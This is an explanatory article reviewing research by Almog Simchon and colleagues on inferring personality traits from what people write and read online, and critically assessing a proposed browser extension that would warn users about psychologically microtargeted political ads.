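# Almog Simchon's work on inferring personality from online behaviour and detecting psychological microtargeting

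## Psychological microtargeting and how personality is inferred from online behaviour

Almog Simchon directs the Computational Social Psychology Lab at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. His staff page, *Dr. Almog Simchon* (Ben-Gurion University of the Negev), lists political polarisation, misinformation and the influence of digital environments on belief among his interests. While at the University of Bristol, he worked with computer scientists Adam Sutton and Matthew Edwards and psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky to study whether people's choice of reading reveals their personality. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (Simchon, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) reports that a statistical model given stories that Reddit users had read could estimate two of five personality traits slightly better than chance. The researchers hoped the work would lead to software that warns people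 when an advertisement seems tailored to their personality.

That kind of tailoring is called psychological microtargeting. It means choosing or wording a message for a person according to their inferred psychological traits, usually without their knowledge. Advertisers have long sorted their audiences, and Simchon and colleagues point out that motorcycle magazines carry few cosmetics ads. But ordinary segmentation uses fairly visible characteristics such as age, sex or a hobby, and a reader of a motorcycle magazine can easily guess why it advertises helmets. Someone who receives a soothing version of an ad because software rated them as anxious has no such clue, and doesn't see the versions sent to other people.

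In politics, the main problem is that a campaign can show a message only to people likely to welcome it, so nobody else gets the chance to object. Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique can promote vaccination or action on climate change, but they worry about uses such as discouraging people from voting or stirring up hatred of another group.

### From traces to tailored messages

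Researchers infer personality from digital traces, the records that online activity leaves behind, such as likes, comments and articles opened. They recruit volunteers who share their traces and fill in a personality questionnaire, then calculate how strongly each trace (liking a certain page, using a certain word) is associated with a high or low score. An analyst can use those weights to estimate a score for anyone whose traces are available, including millions of people who have never seen the questionnaire. The advertiser then writes several versions of a message and sends each to the people it should suit.

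An advertiser can also target people by personality without having a trait score for anyone in the audience. In 2017 Facebook let advertisers select users by their likes, but not by their personality. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used myPersonality, a research database that paired the likes of millions of users with their questionnaire answers. They calculated the average trait score of the people who had liked each page, then picked the ten pages with the highest averages and the ten with the lowest. The introverted likes included "Stargate" and "Computers", and the extraverted ones included "Making People Laugh" and "Slightly Stoopid". An advertiser who asks Facebook for people who like "Stargate" therefore gets an audience that leans introverted.

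Such links can become outdated. For example, Matz and colleagues say that liking "Game of Thrones" may have signalled introversion when the series began in 2011, but less so once it became widely popular. The platforms, which hold far more data than any outside advertiser, could keep their estimates up to date. Facebook registered a patent on inferring personality from users' communications in 2014, though Simchon and colleagues say it is not known whether the company uses it.

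### The Big Five, and what a correlation means

Nearly all of this research describes personality using the Big Five, the standard set of traits. In *Mind Reading or Misreading*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) summarise them as openness to experience (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (organisation, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy, cooperativeness) and neuroticism (emotional instability). People are scored on a scale for each trait rather than sorted into types, and most score near the middle.

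Simchon and colleagues measured the traits with the BFI-2, a 60-item self-report questionnaire with twelve items for each trait. These scores serve as the ground truth, so "accurate" in this field means "close to what people say about themselves". People may flatter or misjudge themselves, and a model trained on their answers reproduces those errors. Some studies use much shorter questionnaires, such as the ten-item BFI-10, which measure each trait more coarsely.

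Researchers usually judge personality predictions by their correlation (r) with questionnaire scores. To calculate r, they convert each set of scores to standard deviations from its mean, multiply each person's two values, and average the products. r ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in people's questionnaire scores that the predictions account for, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

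It is easier to picture how often a prediction puts a person in the correct half of the population, above or below the middle. If predicted and actual scores follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), that chance is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Plot everyone by predicted and actual score, and rescale the cloud of points until it is round. The two lines that separate "above" from "below" now cross at an angle that depends only on r, and the share of people on whom prediction and questionnaire agree is proportional to that angle. At r = 0 the chance is 50%, a coin toss. It rises to 53% at r = 0.1, 60% at 0.3, 67% at 0.5 and 75% at 0.7.

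These odds are poor for judging one person, but an advertiser only needs to be right about an audience on average. Suppose predictions correlate with a trait at 0.3 and the advertiser picks the tenth of the population with the highest predicted scores. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that group's true average is about half a standard deviation above the population average, higher than roughly 70% of people, even though many of its members don't fit the target profile.

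### Facebook likes and matched cosmetics ads

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) made the field famous with *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, a study of 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from Facebook likes correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, while ratings by their Facebook friends reached 0.49. In the terms used above, the predictions would place someone in the correct half 69% of the time and friends would do so 66% of the time, a smaller gap than the headlines suggested. Accuracy depends a good deal on the number of likes. According to Simchon and colleagues' summary, a few dozen were enough to beat friends or colleagues, and 300 were enough to beat a spouse.

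Matz and colleagues tested on Facebook whether such knowledge changes what people do. For a British beauty retailer, they wrote one set of ads for extraverts and one for introverts. They showed both sets to two audiences of women, one selected through a Facebook like associated with extraversion and the other through a like associated with introversion. In seven days the ads reached about 3.1 million users and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw ads matched to their audience's presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw mismatched ads, with about 15 purchases per 100,000 people reached instead of 10. Matching had no effect on clicks.

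Ads tailored to personality also brought in more installs in two further campaigns. People who saw a crossword app ad that matched their presumed openness were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as people who saw a mismatched ad, but the gain came mainly from people low in openness. For a puzzle game whose players tended to be introverted, a restful slogan ("Phew! Hard day?") led to roughly 1.2 times as many installs per person reached as the company's usual one. Matz and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative, because they inferred each person's personality from a single like.

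In 2018, Brett Gordon, Garrett Johnson and Dean Eckles, one of the two inventors named on Facebook's 2014 patent, objected that the study's design did not support this conclusion. Matz and colleagues chose the audience for each ad, but Facebook's software selected which members of that audience saw it, favouring users who seemed likely to respond. Even within one audience, the women who saw the extraverted ad may therefore have already differed from those who saw the introverted ad. Randomly assigning each woman to an ad would have prevented such systematic differences.

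In *Reply to Eckles et al* (2018), Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The pattern supports their argument, because software that found keener buyers for only one of the ads would have raised that ad's sales in both audiences. To produce an apparent matching effect, the software would have had to find keener buyers for each ad only in the audience it was written for. That would be difficult but possible for software that optimises each combination of ad and audience separately.

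Later work has strengthened the general objection. *The A-B Test Deception*, a paper on advertising experiments, describes how platforms' targeting algorithms deliver each ad to a different mix of users, so a test comparing two ads also compares two different audiences. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) reports that the problem was demonstrated in an actual campaign, and warns marketers that such platform tests do not support the causal conclusions of a randomised experiment. Even with random delivery, people who like "Stargate" would differ from people who like "Slightly Stoopid" in more than extraversion. The beauty campaign is therefore decent evidence that fitting ads to audiences selected by their likes can sell more cosmetics, but weaker evidence that personality was the reason.

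Much of the political worry about these methods comes from Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes how Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted what the paper calls the firm's "ostensible" success in swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities. The company closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations. Nobody has established that its profiles changed how people voted.

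### Language models as judges of personality

Much recent research uses large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers had to train earlier text models on writing by people whose questionnaire scores they already knew, and Simchon and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.39 for predictions from such writing. An LLM doesn't need these examples, so researchers can instruct it to read someone's posts and rate that person on each trait, a method called zero-shot prompting.

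Results on ordinary social media posts are modest. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook activity from 1,214 Italian users. They averaged the ratings over both models, both years and ten repetitions, and corrected for measurement error in the questionnaire, but the correlations with self-reports still ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The two models agreed with each other much better, at 0.58 to 0.83, so agreement between them is not a sign that either is right about the person.

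More text does not necessarily make personality inference more accurate. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four LLMs on interviews with 518 American adults, averaging almost 3,000 words each. No correlation between the models' inferences and the participants' self-reports exceeded 0.27. Di Cursi and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4, the cruder task of deciding whether a text showed a trait. Across essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, no combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable.

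Other teams report far better agreement. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial LLMs rate personality from recordings of people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The ratings matched self-reports at least as well as established benchmarks, including the typical agreement between a person and someone who knows them. The study had just over 160 participants and did not test the models directly against friends or family, according to the University of Michigan's press release, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality*, found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 using guided chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With only 33 participants, the 95% confidence interval around 0.38 runs from about 0.04 to 0.64.

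Part of the gap is probably due to how the text was produced. The chats in the Matšenas study used questions written to bring out each trait, such as whether the participant would rather spend the evening after an exhausting day alone or call a friend. Di Cursi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 600 Americans that supports this. GPT-4's estimates reached about 0.45 when the chatbot's role was to assess personality, and were least accurate when it acted as a neutral assistant. The Facebook figures are more relevant to microtargeting, because a microtargeter mostly has to rely on what people happen to post.

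The highest correlations come from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on people whose scores are known. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used the same 518 interviews, on which prompting had failed, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of them. The better of two training runs reached correlations of 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness on the remaining fifth, about 104 people. Results for extraversion varied between the runs, and openness was generally hard to predict. The top figures may be somewhat inflated because the interviews came from five projects, with firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, students and others, and each project asked its own questions. A fine-tuned model could pick up which group a speaker belongs to, and if the groups differ in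 their average traits, that alone would produce some correlation.

LLMs have so far done more to make it easier to infer personality from social media text than to make the inferences accurate. Anyone with access to a chatbot can now attempt it, without volunteers or a questionnaire. ChatGPT also creates a new kind of trace by storing notes about its users between conversations. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study of these notes. The researchers found 2,050 notes in data that 80 people had obtained under European privacy law. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without the user asking, and 52% contained detailed psychological information.

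All these language-model studies depend on produced text, the words a person writes or speaks. Many people read a lot online but post almost nothing, so the only text available for them is consumed text, the words they read.

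## Predicting personality from what people write and read on Reddit

To study what consumed text reveals about personality, researchers need to know who read what, and websites seldom publish that. Simchon and colleagues used Reddit comments as a substitute, treating a comment on a text as a sign that the commenter had read it. Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, and anyone can see which posts a user has commented on. In most subreddits, discussions ramble, so it is hard to tell which text drew a commenter in. The team therefore chose four subreddits devoted to amateur fiction (WritingPrompts, redditserials, nosleep and shortstories), where the story comes first and the comments follow. Each commenter there provides both consumed text (the story) and produced text (the comment).

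The project used two models because few people will fill in a personality questionnaire. Model 1 was trained to predict questionnaire scores from comments. It then estimated the traits of thousands of users who never saw the questionnaire, and Model 2 was trained to predict those estimates from the stories those users read.

### Model 1: from comments to traits

The team sent private messages to 9,475 active users of the four subreddits, offering participants a one-in-ten chance of winning $20 to spend on Amazon. About 12% took part. A total of 1,105 users, including 20 recruited by other means such as Reddit ads, completed the BFI-2 and let the team collect their comments from all of Reddit, about 695,000 in total.

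To protect anonymity, the team didn't record age or gender, so nobody can check whether Model 1 works equally well across ages and genders. It may not, since Peters and Matz (2024) found in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged several traits more accurately for women and younger people.

Model 1 is built on BERT, a 2018 language model that turns each word into a list of numbers. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "bark" gets a different list next to "dog" than next to "tree". BERT gained a general grasp of English from its original training on Wikipedia and books. Simchon and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version five times, once for each trait. Each participant contributed up to 100 comments. The model scored every comment separately, and the average became the prediction for that person. A hundred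 comments might reveal something about a person's character even though a single one, such as "great story!", reveals almost nothing.

The team trained the model on 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 20%. No participant was in both groups, so the model could not do well by recognising someone's writing from training. Its predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.33 on average, from 0.26 for extraversion to 0.39 for openness. With a correlation of 0.33, the model would place a person in the correct half of the population on a trait about 61% of the time.

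Sutton reports a test group of 215 people in *Psychological Microtargeting in Online Environments*, an undated set of slides from midway through the project. With a group that small, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so the ranking of the traits is uncertain. Sutton also describes a harder test, in which the team trained Model 1 on the fiction readers and applied it to 123 users of political news subreddits. The average correlation was 0.24, so Model 1 evidently picks up more than the way people talk about stories. The drop from 0.33 could be due to chance, given that only 123 people were tested.

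In Peters and Matz's study, zero-shot prompting of two newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reached an average of 0.29 on Facebook updates, slightly below Model 1.

The published results in the article by Simchon and colleagues contain some misprints. The 95% confidence interval for conscientiousness is given as 0.25 to 0.28, which excludes the estimate of 0.37. The standard formula gives 0.25 to 0.48 for 215 people, so "0.28" is almost certainly a typing error, which also appears in the slides. The intervals for the size of the prediction errors for extraversion and agreeableness also exclude their estimates, but make sense if swapped. The University of Bristol's record of the article lists no correction. These errors do not affect the conclusions.

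### Model 2: from stories to traits

Simchon and colleagues describe Model 2 as unprecedented, though others had already linked reading to personality. *Predicting Personality from Book Preferences with User-Generated Content Labels* (2017) used the tags that readers attach to books to predict the Big Five from people's favourite books. Model 2 instead uses the text itself, so in principle it can score any text, including one that nobody has tagged or liked.

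The team began with 25,000 users who had commented on 28,000 stories. They drew one story at random for each user, and where several users had drawn the same story, they kept only one of those users. Because they wanted to know what people enjoy, they also used software that rates the emotional tone of text to keep only stories on which the user had commented positively. This left 10,050 users, each paired with a different story, so no prolific commenter could dominate the results and no reader or story could appear in both the training and test data. However, the model had only one story from which to judge each person.

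This time the team did not fine-tune BERT. They ran each story through the standard version, which has twelve layers of processing, and averaged the numbers in the last two layers over the whole text. Each layer supplies 768 numbers, so every story became a list of 1,536 features. They then fitted an Elastic Net, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. It chooses the weights β to minimise

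average squared error + λ [ α Σ|β| + (1 − α)/2 Σβ² ]

The value of λ sets how heavily the formula penalises large weights. The first sum pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, while the second shrinks all weights and spreads them over features that carry similar information. The value of α sets the balance between the two sums. Without the penalty, a regression with 1,536 weights would fit many chance patterns in the training stories.

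Simchon and colleagues first tested Model 2 by splitting the 10,050 pairs into five parts and testing the model on each part after training it on the other four. Its predictions correlated at 0.13 with the traits that Model 1 had inferred from the same users' comments, enough to pick the correct half 54% of the time. This test measured only how well the two models agreed. The researchers then tested Model 2 on the 939 original participants who had both questionnaire scores and a story they had read. The average correlation with the questionnaire scores was 0.05, enough to pick the correct half 52% of the time, and only the correlations for neuroticism and openness differed significantly from zero.

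The table gives the correlations from both tests, along with Model 1's accuracy. The "product" column multiplies the two columns before it.

| Trait | Model 1 and questionnaire | Model 2 and Model 1 | Product | Model 2 and questionnaire (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Agreeableness | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
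| Neuroticism | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.18) |
| Openness | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.17) |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The values in the last column are so low because Model 2 is linked to the questionnaire through Model 1, and both links are weak. If Model 1's errors are unrelated to Model 2's predictions, the correlation between those predictions and the questionnaire scores is the product of the two links, 0.33 × 0.13 ≈ 0.04, which is close to the observed 0.05. Simchon and colleagues do not do this calculation, and its assumption may not hold. The correlation would be higher than the product if stories reveal something about personality that comments miss, and lower if Model 2 learned Model 1's mistakes.

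The results for neuroticism and openness are unlikely to be due to chance, since both would remain significant under a stricter threshold that allows for testing five traits. It is much less clear that these two traits differ from the other three. For every trait, the product lies inside the interval around the observed value (only barely for neuroticism), so the data are also consistent with a weak signal across all five.

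Sutton's slides describe an earlier Model 2, trained on 4,466 users, whose predictions correlated at 0.106 with Model 1's and at about 0.09 with the questionnaires of 689 participants. In that version, agreeableness had the highest correlation, at 0.12, and conscientiousness was also significant. After the training data more than doubled, agreement with Model 1 rose, agreement with the questionnaires fell, and these two traits were no longer significant. Each questionnaire correlation has a margin of error of 0.06 or more either way, so such shifts are not very surprising, but they are another reason not to rely on the differences between traits.

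*The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, a later talk about the project by Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues, gives Model 2's accuracy as 0.08 to 0.19, but that range describes agreement with Model 1. The talk leaves out the lower questionnaire result. Anyone who wants to warn real readers needs that result, because it is the only one that involves what people said about themselves.

Correlation also doesn't reflect whether predictions are uniformly too high or too low. Root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a miss, does. For openness, Model 2's error against the questionnaire scores was 15.7 points, more than twice Model 1's 7.3. A weak model that predicted scores near the average would have a smaller error, so Model 2's raw openness scores are probably off by a large constant. They may still be useful for ranking texts, but not for estimating a person's score.

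Model 3 skipped Model 1 and was trained directly on questionnaire scores. It did worse than Model 2, which the team attributes to the much smaller amount of training data. This is plausible, because random errors in Model 1's estimates make the relation between stories and traits harder to detect without changing its direction, and ten times as many readers can more than make up for that. With about 900 readers, a regression on 1,536 features would have had more weights to estimate than people to learn from.

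### Whether a comment shows what someone chose to read

All three models of reading or writing depend on comments, and Model 2 also relies on commenters having read the story. People often react to posts and links online without opening them. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) tracked what Reddit users did before voting on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they had viewed neither the content nor the comments. On Facebook, *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public posts and found that people had shared about 75% of forwarded links without clicking on them.

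The problem is probably smaller in fiction subreddits, though, because praising a short story takes more effort than voting or sharing. Unread stories would mostly add noise and make Model 2 look worse than it could be. The training data contain no one who reads but never comments, which is a bigger worry because such a model would be most useful for those people.

Another weakness could make Model 2 look better than it is. Model 1 estimated each user's traits from comments across Reddit, and Simchon and colleagues do not mention removing comments on the stories used to train Model 2. If someone praises a ghost story for its terrifying ending, the word "terrifying" may affect Model 1's estimate of that person, and Model 2 may then predict that estimate from the story. The two models would agree because the comment and the story share a subject. One comment among many would make little difference,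 but a devoted horror reader may have left dozens. This could inflate the 0.13 but not the 0.05, because questionnaire answers don't depend on which comments the team collected. The inflation is probably modest, since the 0.05 is no lower than the product of the two links, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

Model 2 also has no information about the stories a reader passed over, because Reddit comments do not record what else was on the screen. It gets the same input from someone who picked the one gentle story on a page of horror as from someone who was offered nothing else. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* that a choice is informative only relative to the alternatives. Using records of Amazon shopping sessions, they had a language model reconstruct what else was on the page, suggest beliefs that would explain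 the shopper's choice, and combine those beliefs into a profile, from which it estimated the shopper's Big Five traits.

A longer record of reading should help as well. Hofmann, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Individual Text Corpora Predict Openness, Interests, Knowledge and Level of Education*, collected the Google histories of 214 German speakers and downloaded the pages listed there, an average of five million words per person. They measured how closely each person's reading related to words that describe openness, such as adjectives from personality surveys, and trained a neural network on those measurements. The network accounted for 35% of the variation in openness in a test group of 35 people, a correlation of about 0.59. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, and the researchers estimate that dependable predictions would require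 around 500 training participants. Search histories also record what people went looking for, which may be more revealing than a story they came across. Still, the gap between this correlation and Model 2's 0.10 for openness suggests that having only one story per reader severely limits prediction.

### Predicting an article's audience

In a companion paper, *You Are What You Read* (Sutton, Simchon and colleagues, 2023), the same four researchers used everything that each participant was known to have read, again taking comments as evidence of reading. They studied about 950 fiction readers with 4,000 stories, and 213 news readers with 19,609 articles. They first tried message attention, a leading method for text that people write. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, learns how much weight to give each text, and predicts a person's trait from the weighted sum. For texts that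 people had read, the correlations averaged only about 0.06.

The small number of participants cannot be the whole explanation, because the same method reached 0.31 to 0.33 on the same people's comments. Sutton and colleagues point to a difference between writing and reading. A comment usually belongs to one person, but hundreds of people with different personalities may read the same article, so the model receives one input with many conflicting answers. It gave nearly every article the same weight, treating none as especially informative.

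They then labelled each article with the average trait scores of its known readers and trained a model to predict that average from the text. Correlations were much higher, reaching 0.34 for neuroticism from news titles and 0.33 from the full articles. For fiction, they ranged from 0.12 for agreeableness to 0.29 for extraversion.

These figures measure how well a model predicts the average personality of an article's readers, so they are not six times better than the 0.06 for individuals. A model might correctly predict that an article's readers are slightly anxious on average and still be unable to tell which of them are anxious. The result can be converted to individuals by multiplying it by the spread of the article averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If the averages vary half as much as individual scores, 0.34 becomes 0.17. Sutton and colleagues themselves ask whether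 the two tasks are similar enough to compare.

In their data the averages varied only somewhat less than individual scores, probably because many articles had just one known reader. This creates a more serious problem, because many of a person's articles would be labelled with that person's own score. With 19,609 articles and 213 participants, each person must have commented on at least 92 articles on average. Suppose a keen follower of Portuguese politics scores high on neuroticism. If 80 of this person's articles are in the training data and 20 in the test data, the model can learn that Portuguese politics goes with high neuroticism and then "predict" the other 20 correctly. It would have matched articles to a reader in the training data, and might fail completely on a stranger with the same interest.

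Sutton and colleagues say they sampled uniformly and split the data into five folds, but they do not say whether they kept each reader's articles in the same fold. The results suggest they did not. Correlations for news articles and titles varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 between folds, about what chance produces when each fold contains some 3,900 separate articles. If each fold had contained about 43 separate people, the correlations would have varied by roughly 0.15, as they did in the message-attention results.

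The team checked for overfitting, in which a model fits quirks of its training data, by penalising large weights. The best news-title result fell only from 0.34 to 0.31, while the fiction results dropped further, with openness going from 0.23 to 0.09. But this check does not remove readers who appear in both the training and test data. Testing on articles whose readers are all new to the model would show whether this overlap affected the results. Outsiders cannot run that test because the researchers withheld the data to protect participants' privacy.

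### Style or topic

To show what the models respond to, both papers identify the words and short phrases most strongly correlated with the predictions. For Model 1, these mostly reflected content, such as video games, family life, swearing and expressions of thanks. For Model 2, they reflected style more, and were mainly pronouns and function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). Stories with more self-centred language were associated with higher predicted neuroticism. Since neurotic people also tend to write "I" and "me" more often, Simchon and colleagues suggest that these people choose texts that sound like themselves.

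In news titles, by contrast, Sutton and colleagues found that topics dominated. Phrases such as "gun control" predicted high neuroticism, and many of the phrases came from major stories of 2021 and 2022, when they collected the data. Titles alone worked about as well as full articles, which is consistent with a model that responds to topics and with the suspicion that many commenters read only the title.

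The difference matters for a detector of microtargeting. A model that depends on the news of 2021 will soon be out of date, whereas pronouns and function words occur in every kind of text, so a model based on style has a better chance of working on something other than fiction. But the evidence for style is weaker than it looks, because both models compute their predictions from the text, and some words will correlate with those predictions even if the predictions are wrong about people. Style can also be a proxy for genre. Nosleep publishes horror stories told in the first person, so a link between "I" and neuroticism may mean that anxious people like self-centred prose, or only that they like horror.

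The five traits were not fully separate. In both papers, words that predicted high neuroticism tended to predict low scores on the other four traits. The researchers connect this with a proposed general factor of personality, a single dimension with neuroticism at one end and the other four traits at the other. If the models detect this factor, a high openness score for a text may partly mean that the text doesn't sound neurotic.

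## Using the reading model to detect targeted political advertisements

Model 2 was trained on amateur fiction, so Simchon and colleagues tested whether it also works on political ads, which a detector of microtargeting has to score. They used Facebook's Ad Library, a public archive, to collect 1,552 political ads aimed at UK Facebook users between December 2019 and December 2021. Model 2 gave each ad an openness score, an estimate of how open to experience the people drawn to its text would be. The team chose openness because the model predicted it comparatively well and because it is easy to explain to non-experts.

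They then took 20 ads from the top tenth of scores and 20 from the bottom tenth, and asked 50 people in the UK to judge how much openness each ad conveyed. The high-scoring ads received higher ratings, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The regression coefficient for the difference was b = 0.7, but the article's main text doesn't give the rating scale, so it is hard to say how large the difference is.

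The result shows that Model 2's highest and lowest scores agree with human judgement on one trait, even for a kind of text it was not trained on. It provides little information about the 80% of ads in between. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom tenths are about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average, so even a modest correlation of 0.3 between scores and ratings would put the two groups' average ratings about one standard deviation apart.

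The raters also judged how an ad sounded, not whether they liked it, and an ad can sound adventurous without appealing to open-minded people. The test included no record of whom the advertisers had tried to reach, so it cannot show that anyone aimed the high-scoring ads at open people.

### The proposed browser extension

Simchon and colleagues suggest building the two models into a browser extension that gradually learns a user's personality and warns them about political ads that seem to be microtargeted. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* supplies a formula for comparing a person with an ad. Put together, the extension would work like this:

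1. Model 1 estimates the user's traits from what they have written online.
2. Model 2 scores the text of each political ad that appears on the user's screen.
3. The extension converts both scores to standard deviations from their averages (z) and calculates the matching score, |z(person) − z(ad)|.
4. If the matching score is suspiciously low, meaning that the ad fits the user very closely, the extension shows a warning.

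If a user's openness is 1.0 standard deviation above average, an ad at 0.9 has a matching score of 0.1 and might trigger a warning, while an ad at −1.2 has a score of 2.2 and would not. Standardising the scores also removes any constant error in Model 2's raw openness scores.

The first step fails for people who post almost nothing. They could answer the twelve openness questions of the BFI-2 instead, which would also be more accurate than Model 1.

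The fourth step is harder to fix. Simchon and colleagues don't say how low a matching score must be to trigger a warning, and a single cut-off would treat users unevenly. Suppose the ads' scores follow a bell curve and the extension warns at any matching score below 0.25. A user of average openness would get warnings on about 20% of ads, because most ads are close to average too. A user two standard deviations above average would get warnings on about 3%, even though someone with an unusual personality is probably a more attractive target for a tailored message.

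Simchon and colleagues' main argument for the approach is that researchers have few alternatives. Platforms do not reveal how their algorithms choose an audience, and the team would like auditors to examine those algorithms. Without audits, they write, reverse engineering of this kind is "the only potential tool the scientific community has" to alert people to microtargeting.

### Why a match is weak evidence of targeting

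An ad can closely fit a reader's personality without anyone having planned it. Every ad has some openness score, and many people will happen to share it. Politics can also produce a match, because people high in openness tend to be more liberal. A liberal reader may see an environmental campaign's ad because they follow environmental groups, and the ad may appeal to open people because the cause appeals to them. Facebook's delivery software could also send adventurous-sounding ads to open people, even if the advertiser never considered personality.

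The detector can also miss microtargeted ads. Model 2 processes only text, so it would not detect an ad that used a photograph or video to appeal to anxious people.

In *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, Lewandowsky and colleagues concede that a match "may indicate (but does not guarantee)" microtargeting. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a less cautious warning in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. Their pop-up told participants that an ad written in a style to suit them was "likely a result of psychological microtargeting". The researchers had matched the ads to the participants in those trials, but on a real website "likely" would often be wrong.

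In a hypothetical example, someone sees 1,000 political ads, and advertisers have targeted 50 of them by personality. The extension flags 40% of the targeted ads and 20% of the rest, which gives 20 correct warnings and 190 false alarms. Only about 10% of the warnings are correct.

Before a warning, the odds that an ad is targeted are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The extension is twice as likely to flag a targeted ad as an untargeted one, so a warning doubles the odds to 2 to 19. For most warnings to be correct, the extension would have to be more than 19 times as likely to flag a targeted ad as an untargeted one. If it still caught 40% of the targeted ads, it could flag at most about 2% of the others.

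The answer also depends on how common targeting is. If advertisers had targeted half of the ads, the same extension would be right two-thirds of the time. Nobody knows the real share. In *What the Political Advertising Regulation Can Do for Researchers (and Vice Versa)*, legal scholar Max van Drunen points out that the lack of transparency after Cambridge Analytica made it hard to establish how far political ads were being targeted.

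To replace the invented 40% and 20% with measured rates, researchers would need a set of ads whose targeting is known. Simchon and colleagues report no test on such ads, and neither do the project's two later papers. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports the closest check. The team had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real ads in one version for people high in openness and another for people low in it, then scored both versions with Model 2. On average, the scores differed in the intended direction, by 0.07 standard deviations for GPT-3 and 0.51 for ChatGPT.

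These figures appear to be the average difference within each pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If so, and if the differences follow a bell curve, the version meant for open people scored higher in about 53% of GPT-3's pairs and 69% of ChatGPT's. Model 2 can therefore detect deliberate tailoring when a capable language model writes the ads. But the comparison was easier than the extension's task, because both versions of each ad were available and a user normally sees only one. The researchers also knew only what each text was meant to do, since no advertiser had sent it to anyone.

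Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, used ads designed for a known personality type, but they tested whether people, rather than software, could spot them.

### The defence of small correlations

Model 2's correlations with questionnaire scores were about 0.1 at best. The team argues that effects of this size can matter. Lewandowsky (in a talk) and Sutton (in slides) both compare them with the correlations between antihistamines and relief from sneezing and a runny nose (0.11), ibuprofen and pain relief (0.14), and extraversion and spending on holiday shopping (0.09). Both accept that a correlation of 0.1 is negligible for a single event, but argue that it adds up over many.

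*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* uses a simulation to estimate how much matching ads to people increases persuasion. Replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match raised the ratings of another 2,490 people in every 100,000 above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. Moving from the worst match to the best did so for 11,405. These ratings don't measure votes, but small margins can decide elections.

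This is a good argument for taking microtargeting seriously, but a poor one for the detector. A campaign only needs to be right on average, but a warning concerns one person and one ad, and the team accepts that the effect is negligible for a single event like that. In the antihistamine comparison, a pill that helps a little on average can be worth taking, but nobody could tell from one person's runny nose whether they had taken it.

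A weak signal could still be useful to researchers who study many people at once. If they knew which ads thousands of people had seen, they could test whether people high in openness tended to receive ads with higher openness scores. About 3,000 independent observations would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.05. Such a study could reveal a pattern across a campaign even if the scores for individual ads were unreliable, but it would need data on who saw each ad as well as the ad's text.

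### Learning from who sees which ads

Volunteers can supply some of this data without the platforms' help. Who Targets Me, a group that monitors online political advertising, offers a browser extension that records the political ads its users see on Facebook and shows them why they were targeted. In Australia, the Ad Observatory project collected ads from volunteers' Facebook feeds between 2021 and 2023, along with questionnaire data about each volunteer. Researchers in 2023 therefore had a limited alternative to reverse engineering from text.

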